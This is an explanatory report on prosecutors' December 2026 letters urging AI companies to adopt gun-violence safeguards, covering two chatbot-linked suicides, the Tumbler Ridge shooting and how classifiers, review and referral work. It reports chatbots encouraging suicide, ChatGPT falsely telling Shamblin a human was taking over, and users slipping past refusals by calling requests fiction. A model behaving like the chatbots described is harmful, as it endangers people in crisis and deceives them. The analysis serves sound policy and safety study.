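# The prosecutors' call for AI companies to stop chatbots encouraging gun violence

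## The prosecutors' letters of December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of American state and local prosecutors, wrote to ten technology companies that run AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The prosecutors asked the companies to adopt five safeguards against the use of chatbots in shootings and gun suicides, and to meet with them. They called the use of chatbots to facilitate shootings an "urgent concern" and a "growing threat", according to *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. They cited the suicides of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, and Zane Shamblin in Texas, and the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada.

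The letters went to ten companies. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Microsoft (Copilot) and the Chinese company DeepSeek make general assistants. Perplexity runs an AI search engine. Meta, Snap and X are social media companies that also offer chatbots, and Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters. The Associated Press left messages seeking comment from the companies and reported no reply. None appears to have responded publicly in the two days that followed.

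### Who signed, and with what authority

Twenty-one prosecutors signed the letters. Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, and Zach Klein, the city attorney of Columbus, Ohio, who co-chair the coalition, led the effort. The district attorneys of the other four New York City boroughs signed too, as did the top prosecutors in Denver and Seattle. FingerLakes1.com's *New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026) also lists the district attorneys of Nassau and Westchester, two suburban counties that border the city. At least a third of the signatures therefore come from New York City and its suburbs.

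A district attorney prosecutes crimes under state law, usually within one county, and is elected in most states. Each New York City borough is a county with its own district attorney. District attorneys ordinarily handle murder and gun trafficking cases. A city attorney defends a city's ordinances and represents it in lawsuits. In some cities, including Columbus, the city attorney also prosecutes lesser offences. When Klein became co-chair, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence (2023) wrote that Klein's office defends the city's power to pass gun-safety measures and also takes on domestic violence cases, drug houses and centres of violent crime.

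Neither kind of office regulates software companies, and the letters are requests with no legal force, so any company that adopts the five safeguards in response will do so voluntarily. A district attorney can investigate crimes and bring charges, though, so the letters will probably be read by more senior staff than a charity's would. AI companies have received similar letters before. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025) announced one from 44 state attorneys general, and the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2025) announced another from 42. Dozens of House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind in June 2026, as Kingdollar (2026) reported in *NC members of Congress call on Google, OpenAI to address chatbot involvement*.

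### The coalition and its earlier letters

Cyrus Vance Jr., then the Manhattan district attorney, and Mike Feuer, then the Los Angeles city attorney, founded the coalition in September 2014 with prosecutors from other large jurisdictions, 23 in all. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *Prosecutors Across the U.S. Announce New Coalition to Curb Gun Violence* (2014) gave the coalition's purpose as finding and promoting "prosecutorial and policy solutions" to gun violence, and announced a national summit in Atlanta that October on subjects including weapons trafficking, domestic violence and mental health. By October 2025, when Bragg took over as co-chair from the Bronx district attorney Darcel Clark, the coalition had 50 members (Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, 2025). If everyone who signed the chatbot letters belongs to the coalition, somewhat fewer than half of its members signed.

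Prosecutors Against Gun Violence now calls itself bipartisan, and its founders called it non-partisan. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups from a conservative standpoint, describes it as an association of prosecutors who support "left-of-center gun control policies". That is a fair description of the positions the prosecutors take together, whatever their parties. The group's *Press Releases* page lists Supreme Court briefs supporting state bans on assault weapons, Hawaii's restrictions on carrying guns on private property, and federal regulation of ghost guns, which are often home-made and which police cannot trace because they have no serial number. The chatbot letters went out one day after the Supreme Court heard a challenge to state and local bans on semiautomatic rifles such as the AR-15.

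So a gun-rights group could reasonably see the letters as one more campaign by people who generally want tighter gun laws. How much this should count against the letters depends on the particular request. Few gun owners would want a chatbot to coach a man who has just said he means to kill someone. There is much more room to disagree about which facts about guns a chatbot should withhold from everyone else, and the coalition's general outlook matters there.

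The coalition has written to private companies before. In May 2022 it asked Visa and Mastercard to stop serving online sellers of ghost-gun parts. Financial institutions later created a merchant category code for stand-alone gun shops, a label on card payments that banks could use to spot buying patterns that suggest trafficking. This was a different and milder measure than the one in the letter, and by March 2023 the coalition had issued a statement about legislation against the code. Companies that adopt voluntary measures on guns may therefore face opposition from lawmakers.

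When Bragg became co-chair, the coalition listed "engaging with the private sector to encourage corporate responsibility" among its plans. The closest precedent for the chatbot letters came in June 2026, when twenty members wrote to the 3D printer makers Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, asking them to install technology that stops printers from producing guns and gun parts. Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026) closely resembles the December appeal, including the phrase "commonsense safeguards" and the request for a meeting. The printer companies, though, had a concrete reason to listen, because New York had just passed a law requiring blocking technology in printers sold in the state, and California and Washington had introduced similar bills. The prosecutors were asking the companies to extend nationwide what they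 already had to build for one large market.

### The five safeguards

The Associated Press account gives the chatbot safeguards in running prose, without numbers. In the order of that account they are:

1. Block information that facilitates gun violence. Companies would change their chatbots so that they do not give tips on illegally modifying a firearm, buying one without a background check or building an untraceable one.
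2. Switch to a crisis protocol, a fixed mode of response, when a user expresses an interest in firearms and also shows violent or suicidal intent. The user should not be able to undo it by reframing the conversation or presenting it as role play.
3. Have people review high-risk conversations that involve firearms, and refer serious threats to police or to mental health crisis teams.
4. Publish the company's firearm safety policies in one place.
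5. Audit those policies for as long as the service runs.

The crisis protocol would apply only when a user both mentions guns and shows signs of a crisis. It would not cover a hunter who asks about rifles, or a suicidal user who never mentions a gun. The latter is left out because the coalition's subject is gun violence. In practice, OpenAI and its competitors would be unlikely to build a crisis mode for gun owners alone, and would more likely include the request in whatever they do for suicidal users generally.

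FingerLakes1.com, which drew on the coalition's letter to OpenAI, reports that the prosecutors want referrals to police or mobile crisis teams (mental health workers who go to a person in distress) "when warranted". This leaves open the hardest decision, which is where to set the referral threshold (the level of risk at which a company tells the authorities about a user). The company will set it unless the prosecutors propose one in the meetings they have asked for.

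Publishing policies in one place looks like the most clerical of the five and may be the easiest to underrate. The prosecutors complained that OpenAI's policies do not specifically mention firearms and only vaguely prohibit the use of ChatGPT for "weapons development, procurement, or use". This complaint is weak on its own, since a firearm is plainly a weapon, but the quoted phrase is a rule for users. A separate document, OpenAI's Model Spec, sets out how the company wants its models to behave, including when a user breaks that rule. Blog posts from different dates describe what OpenAI's staff do afterwards, and the company explained a revision of its criteria for contacting police in a letter to Canadian officials in February 2026. A parent or a police chief who wanted to know what happens when someone threatens a shooting in ChatGPT would have to find all of these and work out which parts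 still apply.

The Associated Press reports that the prosecutors asked for audits over the life of the service, while FingerLakes1.com reports that they asked for audits over the life of the model. The difference could matter because companies replace models every few months, and a new model can handle the same conversation differently from the old one. Audits over the life of the service would have to continue through those changes, with the same tests for each new model, to show whether a safeguard had gotten worse. A useful safety audit is a repeated, documented test of whether a safeguard does what the company says it does. Who runs the test also matters a lot, because a company testing itself has an obvious interest in the result.

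### How a chatbot's safeguards fit together

Most of the requests would change protections that large chatbot companies already have in some form. OpenAI has described its protections in the most detail, at least on the points the prosecutors raise. Its April 2026 post *Our commitment to community safety* divides them into model training, systems that detect risk, and the action the company takes when someone violates its policies. The easiest way to see how each one works, and where it stops, is to follow a single message through them.

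In one invented case, a man spends an evening complaining to a chatbot about the warehouse that fired him. He then writes that the people there will be sorry on Friday, and asks where he could get a gun without a background check.

The message first goes to the language model, the part of the system that writes the replies. The safeguard at this stage is that the model has been trained to refuse certain requests. In outline, the company has the model answer a very large number of requests, people or other AI systems grade the answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that were graded well. OpenAI writes that it trains its models to refuse requests for "instructions, tactics, or planning that could meaningfully enable violence". It also wants them to distinguish such requests from messages that discuss violence for the many other reasons people have, including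 news, history, fiction and plain anger.

This produces a strong tendency rather than a fixed list of forbidden questions. The model generates each reply from the text of the conversation so far. If the man then writes that he is only plotting a short story, that sentence becomes part of the text and can tip the next reply towards helping him. This is why the prosecutors want a crisis protocol that reframing cannot undo. To work as they describe, it would probably need a flag stored outside the conversation that stays on whatever the user types next. The drawback is that a novelist who triggers the protocol by accident cannot talk the chatbot out of it either.

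If the model refuses, and perhaps gives a crisis line number, the man does not get his answer, but nobody else knows that he asked. He still has his plan and his account, and he can continue the chat.

The next layer, the classifier, is used to alert someone. It is a separate automated system that scores a message or a whole conversation for some kind of risk, such as violence against others. A score above the company's chosen cutoff can make the system withhold a reply, show crisis information or queue the conversation for staff to read. Scoring whole conversations helps a great deal, because the man's threat and his question about guns might come an hour apart, and a system that looked at one message at a time could let both through.

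Because real attackers are rare, most of a classifier's mistakes are false positives, meaning harmless conversations flagged as dangerous. In a made-up example, a million conversations in a week touch on guns, and 100 of them come from people planning violence. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else would be performing well. It would find 90 planners but also produce about 10,000 false positives, so fewer than one flagged conversation in a hundred would come from a planner. Other figures would give much the same result, so long as planners are a tiny share of the people who mention guns. The company can raise the cutoff to get fewer false positives, but it will then miss more planners.

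That is the reason for human review, in which trained staff read flagged conversations. OpenAI's older post *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company's systems detect users who are planning to harm others, the conversations go to a small team trained in its usage policies and authorized to act. A reviewer who opens the warehouse conversation can see that the man has named a day, has a particular group of people in mind and does not seem to have a gun yet, details that a score leaves out.

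At five minutes a conversation, the 10,000 in the example would keep about 21 full-time reviewers busy. A company of OpenAI's size can afford that many times over, though the expense would strain a small one. For large companies, privacy is probably a bigger problem than money, because nearly all of those conversations belong to people who have done nothing wrong and who told a chatbot things they may not have told anyone else. Reviewers would also have to work quickly, because a conversation left in the queue until Saturday would be read too late to help the people in the warehouse.

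The reviewer can ban the man's account. A ban is quick and needs nobody's permission, but it protects the company's service more than the man's former colleagues, because he can go to a competitor the same evening and no one outside the company learns anything. OpenAI had banned an account associated with the person responsible for the Tumbler Ridge shooting without reporting it to police. It told Canadian officials that the activity did not meet its threshold for a report at the time.

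The last layer is referral, in which the company reports a user to police or a mental health crisis team. According to FingerLakes1.com's summary of the April post, OpenAI's trained staff can refer cases of imminent, credible danger to law enforcement. The man in the example would probably qualify. Without the day and the question about the gun, he would be an angry man saying that people will be sorry, and a great many people like that never hurt anyone. The older post suggests a different outcome if he had threatened only himself, because OpenAI was not then referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy.

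The prosecutors' sharpest criticism of OpenAI concerns this final step. They wrote that it has no mandatory policy of alerting police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. OpenAI's older post supports this, since the company writes there only that it "may" refer an imminent threat to police. FingerLakes1.com's summary of the April post likewise describes a power to refer and mentions no duty. Reviewers need some discretion when conversations are ambiguous, but if the prosecutors have read OpenAI's policies correctly, a reviewer who finds a credible and imminent threat and does nothing has broken no published rule.

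The requests for human review and referral depend on the company seeing the conversation, and sometimes it cannot. Several of the ten recipients, including DeepSeek, Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have published the weights of some of their models (the numbers that make up a trained network), so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The copy comes with the model's trained refusals, but the developer's staff cannot review a conversation on someone else's machine or refer its user to anybody. For these models, the requests can apply only to the developer's own apps and websites, or to another company that runs a copy.

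### Encouragement and facilitation

The Associated Press headline is about chatbots "encouraging" gun violence, and the coalition said that in some cases chatbots have encouraged users to pull the trigger. The first safeguard on the list, however, is about facilitating violence. A chatbot encourages violence or suicide when its reply approves of it or urges it, and facilitates violence when its reply gives practical help, whether or not it approves.

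Facilitation and encouragement can occur separately. A chatbot that gives the man from the warehouse a neutral, accurate account of how to avoid a background check has facilitated whatever he does on Friday without endorsing it. A chatbot that tells a despairing user already holding a gun that his decision makes sense has encouraged him without giving him any information. Training a model to withhold facts about firearms would prevent only the first reply.

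Encouragement and facilitation also have different causes and probably need different remedies. The prosecutors attribute encouragement to chatbots mirroring what users write, which they say creates an "echo chamber" and can validate harmful impulses. That fits what AI researchers call sycophancy. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and a model trained on those ratings learns to agree. Facilitation comes from a chatbot's ordinary usefulness, since it is trained on a great deal of text and answers questions about it. To reduce facilitation, a company can list categories of information and train the model to refuse to provide them. It can't draw up a similar list for encouragement, which depends on tone and timing, often over a long conversation. A classifier that checks only the user's messages will also miss encouragement, because the harmful words are in the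 chatbot's replies.

The crisis protocol is the only one of the five safeguards that would act on encouragement as it happens. It would take the chatbot out of its agreeable mode once a user has shown intent and mentioned a gun. Human review could catch encouragement afterwards, and an audit could measure it if the auditors tested long and emotional conversations as well as direct requests for information about guns.

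The cases the prosecutors chose give much less support to the first request on their list, for chatbots to withhold information about guns, than to the requests for a crisis protocol and human review. In the two suicides, the complaint against the chatbot is mainly about encouragement, and the dispute over Tumbler Ridge is now mainly about a referral that OpenAI did not make. The first request therefore needs other support.

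## Two suicides by gun and the demand for a lasting crisis response

Two of the three cases in the prosecutors' letters are suicides, and they relate mainly to the request for a crisis protocol that a user cannot undo. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died in February 2024 after ten months of conversations on Character.AI. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old in Texas, died in July 2025 at the end of a conversation with ChatGPT that lasted more than four hours. Both families sued. Most of what the public knows about Setzer's conversations comes from his mother's complaint, which never reached a jury. More is known about Shamblin's because CNN reporters read the logs of his last night.

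### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, when the app was rated for ages 12 and up. He talked mostly with imitations of figures from the *Game of Thrones* franchise, but also with a character that posed as a licensed therapist. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives the fullest account of what followed. Judge Anne Conway treated the mother's allegations as true in that order, as a judge must when defendants ask for dismissal before anyone has presented evidence.

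By this account, Setzer soon withdrew from his family and quit his basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the character Daenerys and felt he had fallen in love with it. The conversations were romantic and at times sexual, and the character asked him to stay faithful to it. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024 his parents confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few last messages with the character and shot himself.

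Setzer had raised suicide with a chatbot before. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes an exchange from the lawsuit's screenshots in which the chatbot asked him whether he had been considering suicide. When he said he was worried about pain, the chatbot replied that this was not a good reason to hold back. The prosecutors quote nearly the same words in their letters, according to the Associated Press story in AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). But in one conversation that the judge reproduced, Setzer told the Daenerys character that he would keep living for its sake, and it promised not to hurt itself either.

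The final exchange is the hardest for any safeguard to catch. Setzer asked what would happen if he came home to the character right away, and it urged him to. This reads as ordinary romantic role play unless one knows that he killed himself afterward. Later in 2024, Character.AI described a new pop-up that shows a crisis line number when a user types certain phrases about suicide or self-harm, as NewsNation's *Woman says teen son died by suicide amid relationship with AI chatbot* reported. That exchange probably would not have triggered it. None of the conversations in the judge's order mentions a gun, either, so the prosecutors' protocol might never have started for Setzer.

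### The Garcia ruling and the settlement

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024. Garcia (2024) claimed wrongful death, negligence, defective design and deceptive trade practices, among other things. She included Google because it had once employed the founders, supplied their company with computing services and, in August 2024, agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that brought them back.

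Character Technologies answered that the suit was an attack on speech. Courthouse News reported that the company's lawyers pointed to earlier suits blaming suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons. In a passage quoted by George Mason University (2026), they also argued that product liability law does not cover services or intangible ideas, and that Garcia had not shown any legal duty. Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app.

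In May 2025 Conway let most of the case go ahead. She allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, much as courts have let a beer seller defend the rights of customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that those words are speech. She found that the company, which had compared its characters to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court protects, had not explained how the two are alike. She also drew on a concurring opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person still makes an expressive choice after handing a decision to an AI.

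That ruling was narrower than some accounts suggest. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, written by the family's lawyers, says the judge found that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires, but she left the question open for a later stage, when there would have been evidence. Free-speech advocates objected even to the narrower ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she got it wrong. They have a point, since people read a chatbot's sentences for their meaning, as they do a book's, and a rule that those sentences are not speech could let a state ban chatbots from discussing politics. But a court could accept that the output is speech and still hold a company responsible for some of the ways it built the app.

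Conway's ruling on product liability took roughly that route, and it matters more for the crisis protocol. Courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products, but she held that Character.AI was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as the lack of an age check, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms. A missing crisis protocol would seem to be a similar defect, while a single cruel reply is closer to the content that product liability law doesn't cover. Conway also found that by releasing the app the company had created a foreseeable risk that it could control.

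No higher court reviewed any of this. In July 2025 Conway denied a request to certify an immediate appeal, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties settled in January 2026. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that the defendants were also settling other families' cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Other judges may adopt Conway's reasoning but are not bound by it.

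### Zane Shamblin and ChatGPT

For *You're not rushing. You're just ready*, CNN reporters Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera reviewed nearly 70 pages of Shamblin's chats from the hours before he died and excerpts from thousands more. He started using ChatGPT in October 2023 for homework. Its early replies were sensible. When he mentioned in January 2024 that he and his father had talked about finding a therapist, it encouraged him to follow through. His family says this changed in late 2024, months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, which wrote more like a person and drew on details from earlier conversations. By the end of that year ChatGPT was answering him in his own slang, and later they said they loved each other.

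Shamblin first hinted at suicidal thoughts on 2 June 2025. ChatGPT replied with a long message that praised his openness and, far down, encouraged him to call 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Two weeks later his father, who could see from the location of his son's phone that he had not left his apartment for days, asked police to check on him. The next day ChatGPT told Shamblin that he did not owe his parents a quick answer. In early July it told him that a human was taking over the conversation. When he asked whether it could really do that, it said no. On 4 July it offered to help him write a short message to let his family know he was alive.

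The last conversation began just before midnight on 24 July, while Shamblin sat in his parked car. He wrote that he had a gun and would kill himself after a few drinks. ChatGPT kept replying for the next four hours. At times it suggested that he could change his mind, but it mostly approved of the decision, and it asked how far along he was. Around four in the morning he wrote that he was about to act, and the first safety message of the night appeared, again promising to bring in a human. He sent his farewell again and received the crisis line's number. At 4.11 he pasted in the farewell again, and ChatGPT praised him and said goodbye.

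The chatbot answered essentially the same message first with a crisis number and then, minutes later, with encouragement. OpenAI has not explained why. This sequence is the best evidence in either case for a protocol that stays on, because a safeguard detected the danger but had no effect on the next reply. The prosecutors' version would also have started hours earlier, since Shamblin repeatedly stated his intent and mentioned the gun.

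His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025, claiming defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They also allege manslaughter, which Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* describes as a first against the company. The allegation supports a civil claim called negligence per se, in which a plaintiff uses the breach of a criminal law to prove carelessness. Only a prosecutor could bring a criminal charge. Tech Justice Law, which helps represent the parents, writes that ChatGPT gave their son instructions. CNN's account of the logs describes encouragement but does not mention instructions.

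OpenAI called the death "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It has given a fuller defence in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and drew him away from people who could have helped, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. That number is less reassuring given Shamblin's logs, where a referral could appear deep inside a message of praise or just before a farewell.

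Causation will be harder for the families to prove. Shamblin had had mental health problems before, and his parents could tell by Thanksgiving 2024 that he was struggling. They say his relationship with ChatGPT changed at about the same time, which would fit equally well if the chatbot made him ill or if he turned to it because he was already ill. Both could be true, and even if ChatGPT did not cause his depression, it could still have made his death more likely that night.

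In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate his case with 11 others, in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the petition, and Raine's father opposed it. Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that by 1 December there were 33 suits, and that a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues.

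### Why a chatbot goes along with a user in danger

Sycophancy is part of the explanation. Models learn from people's ratings to agree with users. A rater who sees one answer, or a short exchange, will often be right to prefer the warm and supportive version, but such ratings don't measure the effect of the three-hundredth supportive answer on someone who has stopped replying to his family. Critics and former employees told CNN that OpenAI had long known of the danger to distressed users, and one of them said the company had given mental health too low a priority.

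Role play also makes it harder for a model to respond to a crisis. A user who chats with a Daenerys character has asked for a character in love, and a model that plays the part well will respond to "I could come home" as the character would. To ask whether the user is safe, it has to interrupt the scene that the user came for and the company sells. ChatGPT had not been given a character to play with Shamblin, but over months it took on something close to a persona, with a nickname he had given it and slang they shared. Memory features carry such a relationship from one conversation to the next. Garcia (2025), testifying to the Senate in September 2025, described chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

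Long conversations can also weaken the effect of safety training. That training is only one influence on each reply, and early in a chat little competes with it. After dozens of pages in which one party has been tender, joking and accepting about death, the most natural continuation is more of the same. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training can degrade over long ones.

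The evidence that chatbots have these tendencies is much stronger than the evidence of how much harm they do. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's legislative commission on technology, lists four design features associated with emotional harm: sycophancy, human-like design, features that prolong conversations and weak ways of ending them. But it finds little scientific evidence so far that they cause such harm across the population. Lawsuits can't fill this gap because families bring them after the worst outcomes, so the court files contain no conversations in which an agreeable chatbot kept somebody talking until the danger passed.

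PolitiFact cites an OpenAI analysis from October 2025, which found that around 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The families' lawyers put its weekly users at more than 700 million that August, which would make roughly a million people a week. The figure is based on what people tell ChatGPT and is not evidence that ChatGPT made them suicidal. But at that scale, a crisis protocol would be in constant use, and even rare mistakes would affect thousands of people.

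### Forty messages, three kinds of check

In an invented conversation, a man and a chatbot exchange 40 messages. In message 5 he writes that he doesn't expect to be alive next month. The talk moves on to his job and a film he liked. In message 27 he mentions that he keeps his late father's gun in the apartment. In message 33 he writes that all of this was for a short story, and he asks for help with the narrator's goodbye letter.

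| The man's message | A check on each message | A check on the whole conversation | A crisis protocol that stays on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: suicidal intent | Probably shows a crisis number once | Probably shows a crisis number once | Starts now if it covers all suicidal users |
| 27: the gun | No action, because owning a gun is ordinary | Combines the gun with message 5, and the risk score jumps | Starts now if it requires a gun, as the prosecutors propose |
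| 33: "it's fiction" | No action, because people write stories | The score may fall again | Stays on, and the chatbot does not write the letter |

Checking each message separately takes the least computing, but it fails here because no single message after the fifth looks alarming. Checking the whole conversation works much better at message 27. It takes more computing, since rereading everything after each of the 40 messages means processing 820 messages' worth of text, though a company could avoid most of that by rescoring only occasionally. Its main weakness appears at message 33, where the user claims the conversation is fiction. A classifier that weighs all the evidence will reasonably give that claim some weight, because such claims are usually true. According to *ChatGPT killed my son* (2025), the Raine family alleges that ChatGPT became more forthcoming once their son presented his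 questions as fiction.

The lasting protocol stays in effect regardless of message 33. But it can't detect anything by itself, so if the classifier misses the connection at message 27, the protocol never starts. It would work best combined with a check that reads the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies. In Shamblin's last hours, ChatGPT's replies alone would have given a classifier ample reason to intervene.

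The prosecutors' protocol applies only when a gun is involved. The table also shows that it would therefore leave the man in the ordinary chat for 22 messages longer than a protocol for all suicidal users would.

### A novelist and a hunter

A novelist might paste in, without introduction, a chapter whose narrator is suicidal and owns a gun. The protocol would start, and her truthful explanation would not end it, because the man in the example might write the same words.

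How bad this is for the novelist depends on details that the prosecutors' request, as the Associated Press reports it, doesn't specify. If the protocol covers only the current conversation, she can avoid it by opening a new one, but so can the man. If it covers her account and changes every reply, she loses a tool she may be paying for, even when she wants a recipe. A reasonable compromise would be to apply it across the account, but only to conversations about death, self-harm and weapons, and to end it after a few days without further warning signs. She would lose some help with one chapter for part of a week. That seems justified if the protocol prevents even a few deaths, though the company should tell her what has happened and when it will end.

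A human reviewer could end the protocol sooner for her, but reviewers could not do this for everyone in her position. If they spent five minutes on each of a million conversations a week, OpenAI would need about 2,000 of them working full time. Reviewing only the conversations that involve firearms is feasible because there are fewer of them. For the rest, the protocol would have to expire after some time. Whether a reviewer who sees real danger should also call a crisis team is a separate decision.

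The hunter's case exposes a different fault. His brother, who is staying with him for the month, is depressed and has talked about dying, so the hunter asks the chatbot what to do about the rifles in the house. Because the conversation mentions suicide and guns, a crude classifier would start the protocol, give the hunter a crisis number for himself and refuse to discuss firearms. That would be a bad failure, because he is right to ask about the rifles. He needs advice on keeping them locked up or out of the house until his brother is better, on how to ask his brother directly about suicide, and on 988, which also takes calls from worried relatives. A classifier should therefore assess whose intent the conversation describes. Because it will sometimes get this wrong, the protocol itself should allow discussion of safe storage.

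### What the protocol should do for someone in crisis

The suicidal man needs that advice as well. Clinicians who treat suicidal people routinely ask about guns and help patients move them out of reach, for example by giving them to a friend for a while. Acute crises often pass within hours or days, and a person who uses a gun has little chance to reconsider or be rescued. A protocol that forbade the chatbot to mention firearms would prevent it from giving this advice, which is one of the most useful things it could offer.

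It is less clear whether the chatbot should keep talking at all. The Shamblins want a court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when a user discusses suicide or self-harm, and to notify an emergency contact when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The prosecutors complain that companies neglect to "flag or terminate" conversations with clear warning signs, but they ask for a change of mode. The earliest versions of ChatGPT refused outright to answer questions about self-harm, and OpenAI later instructed its models to let people feel heard while directing them to support.

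There is a good reason for that change. If someone tells a chatbot what he has told nobody else and it ends the conversation, he may conclude that he can't talk about the subject at all, and he is still alone. But on the night of 24 July 2025, an abrupt ending at one in the morning would have been better than what ChatGPT wrote for the next three hours. The Shamblins' remedy makes sense if OpenAI cannot make a chatbot reliable in a long conversation with a suicidal person. If it can, a chatbot that stays, drops the persona, asks him to move the gun out of reach and keeps asking whom he could call right now seems likely to help more people than one that ends the conversation.

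Therapists have reason to doubt that it can. Grace Berman, a psychotherapist in Washington who works with children and adolescents, told PolitiFact that people are making "mass scale emotional disclosures to systems that were never designed to be clinicians". JCOTS cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 35 per cent of psychologists said they had patients who treated a chatbot as an additional mental health professional.

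Whatever mode a company chooses, the chatbot must not promise help that the company does not provide. ChatGPT twice told Shamblin that a person was taking over, and according to the lawsuit it had no such feature. Someone who believes that help is coming has less reason to call anyone. If the protocol tells users that a person will take over, the company has to have staff on duty at all hours.

### What the companies have changed

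Character.AI introduced its pop-up first, then in late 2025 stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats with its characters. In an NBC News report that Tech Justice Law lists, Garcia said the new policy had come "too late". The ban would have applied to Setzer, who was 14, if the company's age checks had identified him as a minor, but it does not protect adults like Shamblin, who was 23.

In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to better recognise distress and guide people towards help, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. The company also expanded access to crisis lines, added break reminders and parental controls, and began redirecting sensitive conversations to safer models. Redirection most closely resembles the prosecutors' crisis protocol, because a different model writes the replies and the usual one doesn't have to break a pattern formed over months.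 The prosecutors go further by asking that the switch stay in place whatever the user types next.

OpenAI has also released much newer models. The first eight California suits all concern GPT-4o, so Shamblin's case is weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves at the end of 2026. One of the newest suits provides better evidence of that, if its allegations hold up. Charbel Habib, a Lebanese civil engineer, alleges that his 15-year-old son Mathias told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, about five months after the October changes, and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. Mathias died in April. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had acted as a philosophy mentor and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers.

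## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's decision not to alert police

The third case in the prosecutors' letters, a mass shooting, is relevant mainly to their request for human review and referral. Eight months before Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's software flagged her conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence. Staff read them and closed her account, but the company did not tell the police. OpenAI has since apologised, loosened its referral criteria and said that it would report the same account today. It is hard to say whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting.

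### Two accounts and an attack

In June 2025 Van Rootselaar, then 17, described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged her posts. About a dozen employees reviewed them, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer the account to police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to police.

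CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, writes that some OpenAI staff saw a potential for real-world violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. Leadership overruled them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).

Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but it missed her.

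On 10 February 2026, she shot and killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then drove to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, which she had once attended, and killed five students and an education assistant. She fired at police officers and then killed herself. Another 27 people were injured. Maya Gebala, who was 12, survived with permanent brain damage.

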